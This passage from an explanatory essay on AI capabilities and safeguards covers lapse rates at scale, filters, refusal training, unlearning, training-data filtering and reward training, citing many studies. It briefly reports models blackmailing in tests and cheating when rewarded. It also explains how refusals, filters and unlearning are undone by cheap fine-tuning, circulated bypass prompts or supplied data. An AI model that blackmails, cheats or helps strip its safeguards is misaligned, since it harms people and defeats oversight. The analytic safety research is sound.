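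In December, however, Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues reported the best of many methods, and they also describe training that failed to carry over. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. They say their methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating, the propensity Vaid studied.

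A developer can't reliably predict from alignment training alone how far a model's good behaviour will carry over. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values because they had earlier trained on different documents about how they should behave. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common, but it appeared only in December.

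A developer has some reason to expect that a well-trained model will keep declining to attack hospitals in new situations, but no sound basis for saying that the model will lapse only once in a million requests.

### Rare lapses at a large scale

Suppose that a developer could somehow achieve that rate. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would still have

100,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 100 lapses a day

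or about 36,500 a year. If a pharmacy used the same model for 1,000 requests a day, it would wait almost three years, on average, for its first lapse. It would have about a 69% chance of getting through a whole year without one. The argument from equal outcomes looks convincing to the pharmacy and much less so to the company running the large service. A model that lacked the capability would have no lapses at either volume.

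The rate has to cover all requests, most of which give a model no opportunity to do harm. A 2% rate of misbehavior in a test full of temptations therefore can't be multiplied directly by 100 million requests. If one request in 20,000 presented a similar temptation, the overall rate would be 2% of 1/20,000, or one in a million. Attackers can also create opportunities. Once a prompt that gets past the refusals starts to circulate, many more requests will contain it.

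Even if lapses average 100 a day, the daily number can vary widely. It will stay fairly steady if each lapse has its own cause, and the company can then employ enough people to deal with them. But if lapses depend on a shared cue, the service might run for three months without any and then have 9,000 in a day, perhaps because an update changed the standard instructions or a cheat entered a library that many agents use.

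How much this matters depends on the damage each lapse does. If one in 1,000 lapses led to a successful attack on a hospital, there would be an attack every ten days. Monitoring could stop some of them, but Lindsey warns that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

Testing can't easily rule out such a low rate in advance either. Testers would need to see no lapse in about 3 million trials, which is the number of requests the large service would handle in about 43 minutes. Even then, the result would hold only for requests like the ones they tried.

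## Harmful capabilities and the choice between holding back and removing

The surest way to prevent such lapses would be to remove the harmful capability. Developers more often leave it in the model and try to block its use, because this takes fewer resources and nobody has found a reliable way to remove a capability from a model that already has it.

The available remedies act on different things:

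| Remedy | What it changes | What happens to the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits and filters | The deployment | It goes unused: the model has it, but the output doesn't reach the user |
| Refusal training | The model's propensity | It goes unused: the model has it and declines |
| Unlearning | The model's knowledge | Developers intend it to be absent, but usually only suppress it |
| Filtering of training data | What the model learns in the first place | It is absent or much weaker, until someone supplies what is missing |

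### Filters and access limits

The filter on a hosted model is usually a *classifier* trained to recognise forbidden subjects in users' requests or the model's answers. Companies combine it with identity checks on customers and with staff who investigate suspicious accounts.

These measures are easy to correct. If a filter blocks legitimate questions about toxicology, the company can loosen it. If someone finds a way past the filter, the company can close the gap for every user at once. The company can also act against particular users. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Anthropic's Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them, though Gounder points out that it did so voluntarily.

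But a filter protects only the conversations that pass through it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that for 11 months Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were not running on its contractors' chats with its models. During that time, a contractor who wanted dangerous help would not have had to get past those classifiers.

A developer loses control of these measures when it releases an *open-weight* model, one whose weights anyone can download. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore shifts risk reduction into the model's initial training and the wider AI ecosystem.

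### Refusal training

In refusal training, a developer shows the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, until refusing is by far its most likely response. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of research on how models work internally, describes the view that safety fine-tuning often puts a "wrapper" around existing capabilities without fundamentally removing them.

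The wrapper comes off easily when someone has the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reviewed earlier attempts to make safeguards that withstand tampering. They found that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could consistently undo them. (A step is one update of the weights, based on a small batch of examples.)

Strengthening a model's refusals helps only against attacks the developer anticipated. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, trained some models to keep refusing under one known type of tampering. Under that tampering, these models still refused at least 88.8% of the time, while ordinary refusal training failed completely. But when they fine-tuned both kinds of model to stop refusing, the refusals failed in all six models after eight steps, the smallest amount of training they measured.

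### What would count as removal

Unlearning is the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model. Some methods lower the probability of particular answers, while others scramble the model's internal signals when a forbidden subject comes up. If unlearning worked perfectly, it would turn an unused capability into an absent one.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers use the word far too loosely. In its original sense, unlearning starts from a training set D and a precisely specified part of it, the *forget set* F. The procedure succeeds only if the result is indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch without F. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models, and the exact definition therefore compares whole ranges of possible results:

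distribution of Unlearn(model trained on D, F) = distribution of models trained on D without F

This is rarely achievable for large models, so researchers usually settle for an approximate version, in which a measure of the distance between the two distributions must not exceed a chosen tolerance τ. Both versions use the retrained model as the point of comparison.

A model can therefore fail the standard by refusing to discuss a topic. Suppose a publisher makes a developer delete one textbook that mentions the interaction between carbamazepine and the pill. A model retrained without that book would probably still know about the interaction from other books and discuss it, so an assistant that refuses to discuss carbamazepine would not match the retrained model. A model can also fail by retaining too much. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model that learned mathematical reasoning from worked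 solutions its developer had no right to use. If the model can no longer answer those particular questions but still uses what it learned from them to solve other hard problems, the data still influences it.

Much of what researchers call unlearning aims at something other than removal. Yoon and colleagues sort it into lowering the probability of outputs, obscuring internal signals, overwriting facts, training refusals, and filtering at the time of use. They accept that all of these can be valuable, but want papers to name them accurately. One example is WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking that serves as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Researchers count a lower score on WMDP as successful unlearning. Yoon and colleagues say the score measures suppression, because nobody compares the model with one that never saw the material.

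The strict standard fits some requests better than others. If a person asks a company to delete her records, the forget set is a list of documents. If the request is to make a model forget how to attack hospitals, someone has to decide what belongs in the forget set, including how much ordinary knowledge of networks to remove. Even perfectly deleting every document about attacks might leave the capability in place, if the model could work it out from the rest of its training data.

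In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) survey the methods published up to mid-2026. They distinguish suppressing a behaviour, weakening the internal traces of the knowledge, and true forgetting, which they define by the same comparison with a retrained model. They argue that suppression can be enough to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, but that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting. None of the methods they reviewed reliably achieves true forgetting.

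### How much comes back after unlearning

Researchers can test for suppression by making a model unlearn facts they taught it themselves. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) used facts about 200 fictitious authors, which the models couldn't have learned anywhere else. They translated the facts, written as English questions and answers, into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They then taught the facts to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Google's Gemma2-9B, and made the models unlearn those about two of the authors. They repeated this with five different pairs of authors.

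Unlearning seemed to work within a single language. When Qwen had both learned and unlearned the facts in English, its score on English questions about those authors fell by 90 points, from 93. The effect often didn't carry over to other languages. A model that had learned the facts in German scored 90 on German questions. Unlearning in English lowered that score by 41 points, and unlearning in Chinese lowered it by only 3.

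Xiang and colleagues then looked inside the models and found that unlearning had mostly changed the later layers, which turn a representation shared across languages into words. The early layers, which hold that representation, were largely unchanged. The researchers recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Their main unlearning method had trained the models to prefer an answer such as "I don't know" to the true one, which Yoon and colleagues would classify as refusal. That makes it less surprising that the facts survived, but a developer who looked only at the 90-point drop would have thought they were gone.

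Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain mathematically how a fact can vanish from a model's output and remain inside it. Suppose that one direction in the model's internal signals carries the fact. Let μ be the average strength of the signal for a given fact, and let τ² be the variance of the random noise around it (this τ has nothing to do with the tolerance above). Let ε measure how strongly the model's final step, which turns internal signals into scores for the next word, reacts to that direction. Under some assumptions about the noise, they prove that

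information about the fact in the output ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

information about the fact in the internal signals ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

Var(μ) and N(μ) both describe how much the signal differs from one fact to another. ε appears only in the first line. If training stops the final step from using the direction at all, ε is zero and nothing about the fact reaches the output, but the lower limit on what the internal signals contain doesn't change.

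This proves only that such a split can occur. To see whether it does, Reisizadeh and colleagues used three standard benchmarks to test models from which leading methods had supposedly removed information. They recovered a substantial amount of it from the models' internal layers, even where the outputs suggested it was gone. In one test, the correct answer to a question about a news story was 2005. Models treated with three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but the researchers could still read 2005 from a layer near the end of each network.

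They also built a method that trains directly against such readings, and it left no trace of the year at either level. On the news test, after renewed training, the model treated with this method reproduced 61% less of the removed text word for word than a model treated with an earlier method designed to resist relearning. It did only 19% worse on questions about the text's content.

Das and Roy (2026) took a more selective approach in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, which came out in November. They first looked for the parts of a network that matter most for a dangerous subject by swapping internal signals between dangerous and harmless questions on the same topic. In Qwen3-8B, the most important fifth of the parts accounted for about 58% of the effect. Das and Roy then changed only a small share of the weights in those parts, and steered the changes away from directions that the model's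 other abilities depended on.

The model's average score on the WMDP questions fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, while the model retained 95.8% of its general performance. A cruder method that changed weights throughout the model reached a similar score but retained only 87.4%. Guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions, so the model kept more than a third of its original advantage over guessing. The knowledge also returned more slowly when the model was retrained than with the other methods Das and Roy compared, though they describe the recovery as "delayed rather than prevented".

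### Removing a skill instead of a fact

A skill may be harder to remove than a list of facts, because it shares much of the network with neighbouring skills. Proud and Fram, of the AI company Reflection, tested this using a harmless skill in place of a harmful one. They tried to make Qwen3-8B unable to write working Perl programs while keeping its ability to write Python and Bash.

When all the layers of the network were changed, the model's skill at Perl declined slowly and then collapsed. In one run, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which leaves a developer little chance to stop at the right moment. In a separate set of five runs, three damaged the model's Bash skill too much before removing enough of its Perl skill. Another five runs added Bash to the material the model was supposed to retain, but all five still damaged Bash first.

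Changing a single layer did less damage elsewhere. All five single-layer runs reduced Perl performance without exceeding the limits on other damage, but every edited model regained at least half of what it had lost after training on eight examples.

The gentle edits could also be partly lost when the model was saved. Developers usually train a model with very precise numbers and release it with rounded ones, and rounding can erase a small change. In some early runs, the measured effect of unlearning was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copy than in the version still in training. Developers who tested only the training version could release a model that had unlearned much less than they had measured.

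Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training "cannot carry an open-weight safety case on its own". Their models were small by current standards, and they studied Perl rather than a harmful capability. But a developer who wanted to remove a model's ability to attack networks and keep its ability to defend them would face at least as much overlap between the two.

### Keeping the material out of training

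It may be easier to stop a model from learning something than to make it unlearn it. O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. They tried two filters, both based on a list of suspicious terms. The stricter filter, which needed less computing, removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8.4% of the main training set. The more careful one used a classifier to check those documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

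The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous material, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on some 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose quickly weakened those safeguards, but it didn't give the filtered models knowledge they had never had.

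Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve ability in biology. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, this filtering reduced medical ability as much as cutting the computing used for ordinary training by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for filtering whole documents. The model scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions and lost a little ability in biology.

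Restoring the model's command of medicine also took 13 times as much text as it did after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much with whole-document filtering. This 1.5-fold advantage is far smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues found, so the benefit evidently depends on the subject, the model and the filtering method.

Rathi and Radford deliberately built a model that is, in effect, the uninformed pharmacy assistant. It still answered questions about health, but some of its answers were gibberish and others were fluent and false, such as one that listed cancer among the possible causes of dry lips. A developer would therefore still want the model to refuse such questions. The model trained with medical words removed learned to refuse medical questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions, although one might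 expect refusal to be harder to teach when a model doesn't know the subject. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

A developer can go further and suppress the knowledge *while* the model is training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered the training data and also repeatedly pushed a model with a billion weights away from medical text during training. To bring this model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much medical text as for a model trained with filtering alone. By the strict definition this isn't unlearning, because the model is harder to teach than one that never saw the material, though a safety team would want that difference.

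### How cheaply someone can add what was left out

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering by O'Brien and colleagues with ten thousand steps of fine-tuning would cost less than $100. This assumes the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model.

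In their own experiments, Maiwald and colleagues used models that learn from protein sequences instead of human language. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and a malicious user might apply them to a virus. The team trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins. Leaving out viral proteins made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations, but left their predictions for other proteins almost unchanged.

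Further training on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. This cost under $80 for the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. The extra training used at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of the 315 billion in the original training. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models.

These figures also imply a limit on what unlearning could achieve. A perfect method would leave a model as if it had never seen the material, so the model would be as easy to teach as a filtered one. If teaching a filtered model costs $100, perfect unlearning would protect only against people who can't or won't spend $100. An absent capability usually costs more to obtain than a suppressed one, so it offers better protection, but the cost can still be very low.

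AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) mentions that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing their weights. On this evidence, filtering is a weak justification unless something else stops attackers from getting the filtered-out data.

### What filtering doesn't prevent

A model can use a fact it hasn't learned if someone gives it that fact. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and tested the models with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. O'Brien and colleagues note that this result matters less than it seems when the information is easy to find, because a user could find it without the model.

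A safeguard added after training stopped the filtered models from using such passages, so the two methods complement each other. But none of the combinations tested withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information.

Some capabilities may also arise from material that no filter would catch. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved question, since models can infer a surprising amount from scattered clues. An experiment with harmless material suggests how large the effect can be. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained small models on children's stories sorted by topic, leaving out every story on a given topic, such as deadlines. The model trained without deadline stories still predicted their text as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through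 training, because most of what it takes to follow such stories can be learned from the others.

Hacking is probably more like the stories than like virology. A developer could remove every document about attacks, but the model would still learn about networks, programs and common mistakes from ordinary technical writing, and that knowledge makes up much of the skill. Knowledge of a particular family of viruses depends more on material that a filter can recognise.

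Filters also remove harmless material and miss harmful material. *Open Technical Problems* describes an approach that discarded many harmless documents, and criticizes developers for often not reporting how much they removed. Some filtering is also very general. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal information, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for the future. Such general filtering provides very little evidence about whether a model can help with a weapon.

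### What removal costs defenders and scientists

Dangerous capabilities often have legitimate uses, so developers face a choice between providing a capability to everybody and withholding it from everybody. Roland and colleagues call this the dual-use dilemma.

The protein models give an idea of what researchers lose when a capability is withheld. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, they got much better at predicting the effects of mutations. With viral proteins filtered out, they made only 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins, compared with 99% on other proteins. A vaccine researcher who relied on the filtered model would miss most of that progress. She could restore it for the same $80 as an attacker if she had the data and someone to do the training, so a safeguard this weak is only a small obstacle for experts too. Stronger removal would give more protection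 but would also take more away from her.

If a developer removed a model's ability to find security flaws, security teams could no longer use it for that work, while attackers could turn to another model. A filter can exempt trusted users, but removing a capability from the weights takes it away from everyone who uses them.

Roland and colleagues propose a way around this. They add small modules to a network, one for each sensitive subject, and train it so that text about virology, for instance, mainly changes the virology module. Switching that module off removes most of the capability. In their tests on virology, hacking, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, the network with the relevant module off performed close to a separate model trained on filtered data, and it resisted a modest amount of fine-tuning about as well.

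One training run can therefore supply a full version for a vaccine laboratory and a public version that lacks the capability. Filtering a single model cannot produce both. For five versions, this approach cost a fifth as much as training five filtered models. The developer would have to guard the modules, though, because anyone who stole the virology module would have the missing part already trained.

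Censors can use the same techniques. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment research may be helping censors, cites a report that Chinese AI companies start by filtering out "problematic" information. A model trained without documents about a massacre can't mention it, and users see no refusal to alert them that anything is missing.

### Hosted and downloadable models

Holding a capability back may be enough for a hosted model, because the developer can monitor its use and correct the safeguards, while defenders and scientists keep supervised access. This depends on the developer keeping the weights secure and running its safeguards in every deployment, which Anthropic didn't manage with its contractors. The harm must also be slow or small enough for the developer to correct the safeguards in time.

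Where one lapse could be catastrophic, even a hosted model would be safer without the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an arrangement that takes advantage of the main weakness of filtering. A company could train its model on filtered data and connect it to a database of the missing information only for users it trusts. Everyone else would get a model without the information, and the company could correct or withdraw the database at any time.

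Holding back a capability in a downloadable model isn't enough against a determined attacker, who can leave out the filter, train away the refusals and probably recover much of what unlearning hides. Only the capability's absence would protect against such an attacker, and only while adding it takes more resources than the attacker has or than getting the same help elsewhere. Current methods of filtering training data don't make adding it that hard for someone with the right data and modest skills, though they may stop people who have neither.

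Proud and Fram think open-weight models have not yet reached the point where removing capabilities from the weights is critical, so researchers still have some time to improve removal methods. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling the data as well. Their models became good at a family of viruses mainly by training on that family, and leaving that family out had little effect on how they handled others. An attacker who couldn't get the sequences would therefore have trouble restoring the capability, however much they spent. For proteins, however, most of the relevant data is already public.

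## Useful capabilities and the choice between drawing out and teaching

Unlike a developer worried about hacking, the pharmacy wants both of its assistants to do more. The informed assistant only has to apply the information it has about carbamazepine, and an instruction to check for interactions may be enough. The pharmacy's software could also make the assistant list the customer's medicines and consider each one before answering. If the assistant still leaves out warnings, its developer could change the reward in training to penalize answers that omit a danger. The uninformed assistant lacks the information, so it needs new training data, a drug reference it can search, or a different model.

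Either assistant may get little benefit from a remedy meant for the other.

| Remedy | Likely effect on the informed assistant | Likely effect on the uninformed assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction or checklist step | It starts to warn customers | It checks, finds nothing and may tell the customer she is safe |
| Reward for giving warnings | It warns more reliably | It warns about everything, or makes interactions up |
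| Pharmacology texts in training | It answers the pharmacist in more detail and still doesn't warn customers | It can answer the pharmacist, but may not warn customers |
| Drug reference it can search | It may never search it | It warns customers if something prompts it to search |

Some of these mistakes are worse than others. Giving the informed assistant more pharmacology wastes money but leaves customers no worse off. Telling the uninformed assistant to check can do harm, because if it tells a customer that her medicines are safe together, she has less reason to ask a pharmacist.

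Teaching the uninformed assistant the pharmacology may also not be enough, because it may then behave just like the informed one, answering correctly when asked and otherwise saying nothing. Training examples in which an assistant volunteers the right warning would teach both the fact and the habit of volunteering it.

The pharmacy can look up a simple fact in a drug interaction database, so it doesn't have to decide which remedy to use. But no database lists how to adjust a guideline to one frail patient, and that kind of judgement often went wrong in Normand and colleagues' medication reviews. For a task like that, someone has to find out what is failing before choosing a remedy.

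### Finding the step that fails

One way to find the fault is to hand a model parts of the solution and see whether it can do the rest. Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, did this with 12 models that work with images and video. They divided ten tasks into 46 smaller ones and recorded which of these depend on which. A step's *prerequisites* are the other steps whose results it needs. The researchers then measured how often a model gets a step right under three conditions:

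- **Natural capability:** the prompt contains no help.
- **Intrinsic capability:** the prompt contains the correct answers to all the prerequisites.
- **Resilience capability:** the prompt contains wrong answers to the prerequisites.

If a model's intrinsic capability on a step is far above its natural capability, it can do the step, but something earlier is going wrong. If both are low, the model has trouble with the step itself.

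In one task, a model sees several pictures of a scene and has to put them in order of time. Accuracy was only 27%, which looks like a poor grasp of time. But the order also depends on where each camera was pointing. When Hu and colleagues supplied the correct viewpoints and nothing else, accuracy rose to 65%. The share of failures this recovered was

(0.65 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.52

so at least half of the failures were ones that the right viewpoint could fix. Viewpoint wasn't even the prerequisite that the models did worst on when tested separately. In tasks with many prerequisites, supplying the most helpful one gave 76% of the benefit of supplying them all, while supplying the one with the lowest score gave only 36%. A developer who simply works on a model's weakest skill may therefore see little improvement in the whole task.

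Across all the tasks, steps that required reasoning or counting had the lowest natural capability, at 41%. With correct prerequisites, their score rose to 72%, which removed 54% of the errors. Steps about space and time kept about three quarters of their errors. A company that relied on the low reasoning score alone might have paid for more training in reasoning when the models were often misreading the pictures.

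Wrong prerequisites made perception worse in all 12 models but slightly improved reasoning in 10 of them. One explanation is that even a wrong answer shows the model which questions to consider. Hu and colleagues therefore gave two of the models the prerequisite questions without answers.

| What the prompt contained | Average accuracy of the two models |
|---|---|
| No help | 53% |
| The questions only | 58% |
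| The questions and correct answers in words | 71% |
| The same, with marks on the images where useful | 74% |

Questions without answers, which are much like checklist steps, added five points. Supplying the correct answers, as a good reference tool would, added another 13. On these tasks, reminding a model what to look for helped much less than telling it what was there. The pharmacy may be different, because a question could draw out a fact the model learned in training much more easily than a detail it has misread in a picture.

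The same procedure would distinguish the pharmacy's two assistants, provided the pharmacy asks each one about the interaction before supplying the answer. Both would have high intrinsic capability, since even the uninformed assistant could give the right advice after reading that carbamazepine weakens the pill. The gap between natural and intrinsic capability shows that a prerequisite is failing, but not whether the model lacks it or leaves it unused.

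| What the pharmacy adds to the customer's message | Informed assistant | Uninformed assistant | Assistant that leaves out unwelcome facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No warning | No warning | No warning |
| A question about whether carbamazepine affects the pill | Warns | No warning | No warning |
| The fact that it does | Warns | Warns | No warning |

If an assistant reads the fact and still gives no warning, it probably needs a different reward, although it might have failed to connect the fact with the customer's question.

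Supplying prerequisites can reveal the answer. In a maze task, every step had the same answer, so Hu and colleagues showed models the path so far without the earlier answers. People also have to choose the steps, and the researchers don't claim that their lists are complete. If a tester leaves out an important prerequisite, they will blame the final step for failures that the missing prerequisite caused.

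### Whether training by reward teaches new skills

Rewarding an assistant for correct warnings seems to require that it sometimes gives one. Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether training by reward can do more than make existing skills reliable.

The argument concerns *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. This training teaches a skill if the model learns to solve problems it never could before, and draws out a skill if the model only solves more often what it used to solve occasionally.

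To tell these apart, researchers use *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a pass@1 of 5%. Over 64 attempts, its chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^64 ≈ 0.96

or about 96%. Raising p from 5% to 50% would make pass@1 ten times as high but could add only about four points to pass@64.

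Training can even raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@64. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and after training it solves one 90% of the time and the other never. Its average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while its average pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained by reward with their starting models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They found that the trained models did better when each had one attempt, but the starting models caught up and overtook them over tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a starting model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, while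 the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

The starting models could already solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reward training doesn't produce fundamentally new reasoning. They found that *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, did expand the range of problems the model could solve.

### Lucky answers

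When a mathematics problem has a simple answer, a model can reach it by faulty reasoning, and this becomes common over hundreds of attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt as successful only if its answer was right and another model judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the reward-trained model outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

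They also explain why rewarding only answers can improve reasoning. Let c be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to a correct answer, and β the chance that faulty reasoning does. The average reward is cα + (1 − c)β, and training strengthens attempts in proportion to how far they exceed that average. On average,

correct reasoning exceeds it by (1 − c)(α − β)

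faulty reasoning falls short of it by c(α − β)

Suppose 20% of attempts use correct reasoning (c), and correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time (α) while faulty reasoning does so 30% of the time (β). The average reward is then 0.42. Correct reasoning earns 0.48 more than this average and faulty reasoning 0.12 less, so training makes correct reasoning more common. But if c is zero, there is no correct reasoning to reinforce. The proof therefore shows how training makes correct reasoning more frequent when some is already present, which is compatible with Yue and colleagues' conclusion.

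Luck also can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the starting model's correct answers to the hardest questions in one set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of the 25 questions it got right, the model had at least one properly reasoned solution. The pattern also appeared in programming, where code has to pass a series of tests and guessing rarely works.

### Gains hidden by losses

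Pass@256 could also fall even though training adds new skills, if it destroys more old ones. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some problems the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but a larger number went from solvable to unsolvable.

They blame the choice of practice problems. During training, a model typically gets eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated chance of a success in 256 attempts is already virtually 100%, so more practice on that problem can't raise pass@256. It can only make the model favour one type of solution over others. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training set, average pass@1 on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

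In November, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. Their model learned mostly from problems it already found easy. Training only on hard problems helped it solve some new ones, but it forgot how to solve easy ones if this went on too long. Both teams compared ordinary reward training with training that concentrated on hard problems.

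| Test and study | Attempts | Starting model | Ordinary reward training | Concentrated on hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench, Chen and colleagues | 256 | 78.5% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| Minerva, Chen and colleagues | 256 | 80.9% | 72.4% | 81.1% |
| AIME 2025, Chen and colleagues | 256 | 53.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| OlympiadBench, Nguyen and colleagues | 128 | 68.8% | 67.9% | 69.9% |
| Minerva, Nguyen and colleagues | 128 | 53.9% | 48.8% | 53.0% |

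Concentrating on hard problems mostly prevented losses. The only large gain over a starting model was on AIME 2025, where ten points equal three of the 30 problems. The models had 7 billion and 3 billion weights, so these results may not carry over to much larger ones.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that problems a model always fails give standard training no successful reasoning to strengthen, although its title suggests that training with a planned curriculum may do better. Chen and colleagues' method can still use these problems, because it makes the failed attempts less likely and so makes other responses more likely. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a model practising smaller tasks it can already solve, then combining them into reasoning it didn't have before.

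### Where the dispute stands

Practical experience also differs. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the maker of the coding tool Cursor, reports that reward training raised both average performance and the best result of several attempts. Cursor sells the model, so it has an interest in reporting good results. But it never trained on the same problem twice and gave the model more hard problems in the later stages, which fits the explanation from Chen's and Nguyen's teams.

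*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the opposite result. The starting model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, and the reward-trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved. The team therefore cancelled a longer training run. That was a reasonable way to save money, but 30 problems is a small test, and the team hadn't tried the longer and more varied training that other researchers credit with producing new skills.

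Studies of models' internal workings mostly support the view that reward training draws out existing skills. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reward training changed what models were likely to output but not how they represented arithmetic errors. Nguyen and colleagues found that reward-trained models stayed so close to their starting models that a simple linear approximation predicted their outputs well. The same approximation failed badly for models trained on written examples.

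The two sides also disagree partly about what counts as new. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has about a 46% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. Chen and colleagues checked for sampling noise, but some of the "new" solutions may still have been very rare ones that training made common.

For most users, training an assistant to do often what it now does rarely is as useful as teaching it something new. An assistant that warns about carbamazepine 5% of the time would almost certainly do so at least once in 64 attempts, but the customer gets only one answer and couldn't tell which was right even if shown all 64. Reward training could help that assistant a great deal. The uninformed assistant produces the warning only by guessing, so written examples or a reference tool are a much safer choice for it.

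### Stating the right course and doing something else

A model can describe the right action and then not take it. An assistant might write in its reasoning that it should ask which other medicines a customer takes, then reply without asking. Giving it more information wouldn't help, because it has already worked out what to do.

Wen and colleagues describe this case as α below 100%, meaning that correct reasoning sometimes ends in a wrong answer. They expect α to rise during reward training as the model's reasoning becomes sounder.

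That assumes the written reasoning guides the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether it does, and whether a reader could work out the answer from the reasoning alone. Scores on both tests reliably improved only on tasks where reward training had raised accuracy by more than 50 points. If the reasoning has little influence on what a model does, improving it may not change the model's actions.

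Some remedies act on the link between having a capability and using it. Cursor's model sometimes wrote items on a to-do list and left them unfinished, so the company penalized this during training. Greenblatt's checklists and second reviewers served a similar purpose without training, by making models go back over work they had called complete.

Teaching a model to explain the right course of action can also change what it does, as it did in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments with ethical dilemmas. But an assistant that forgets to check for interactions may only need something to make it check.

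### How much useful skill is still untapped

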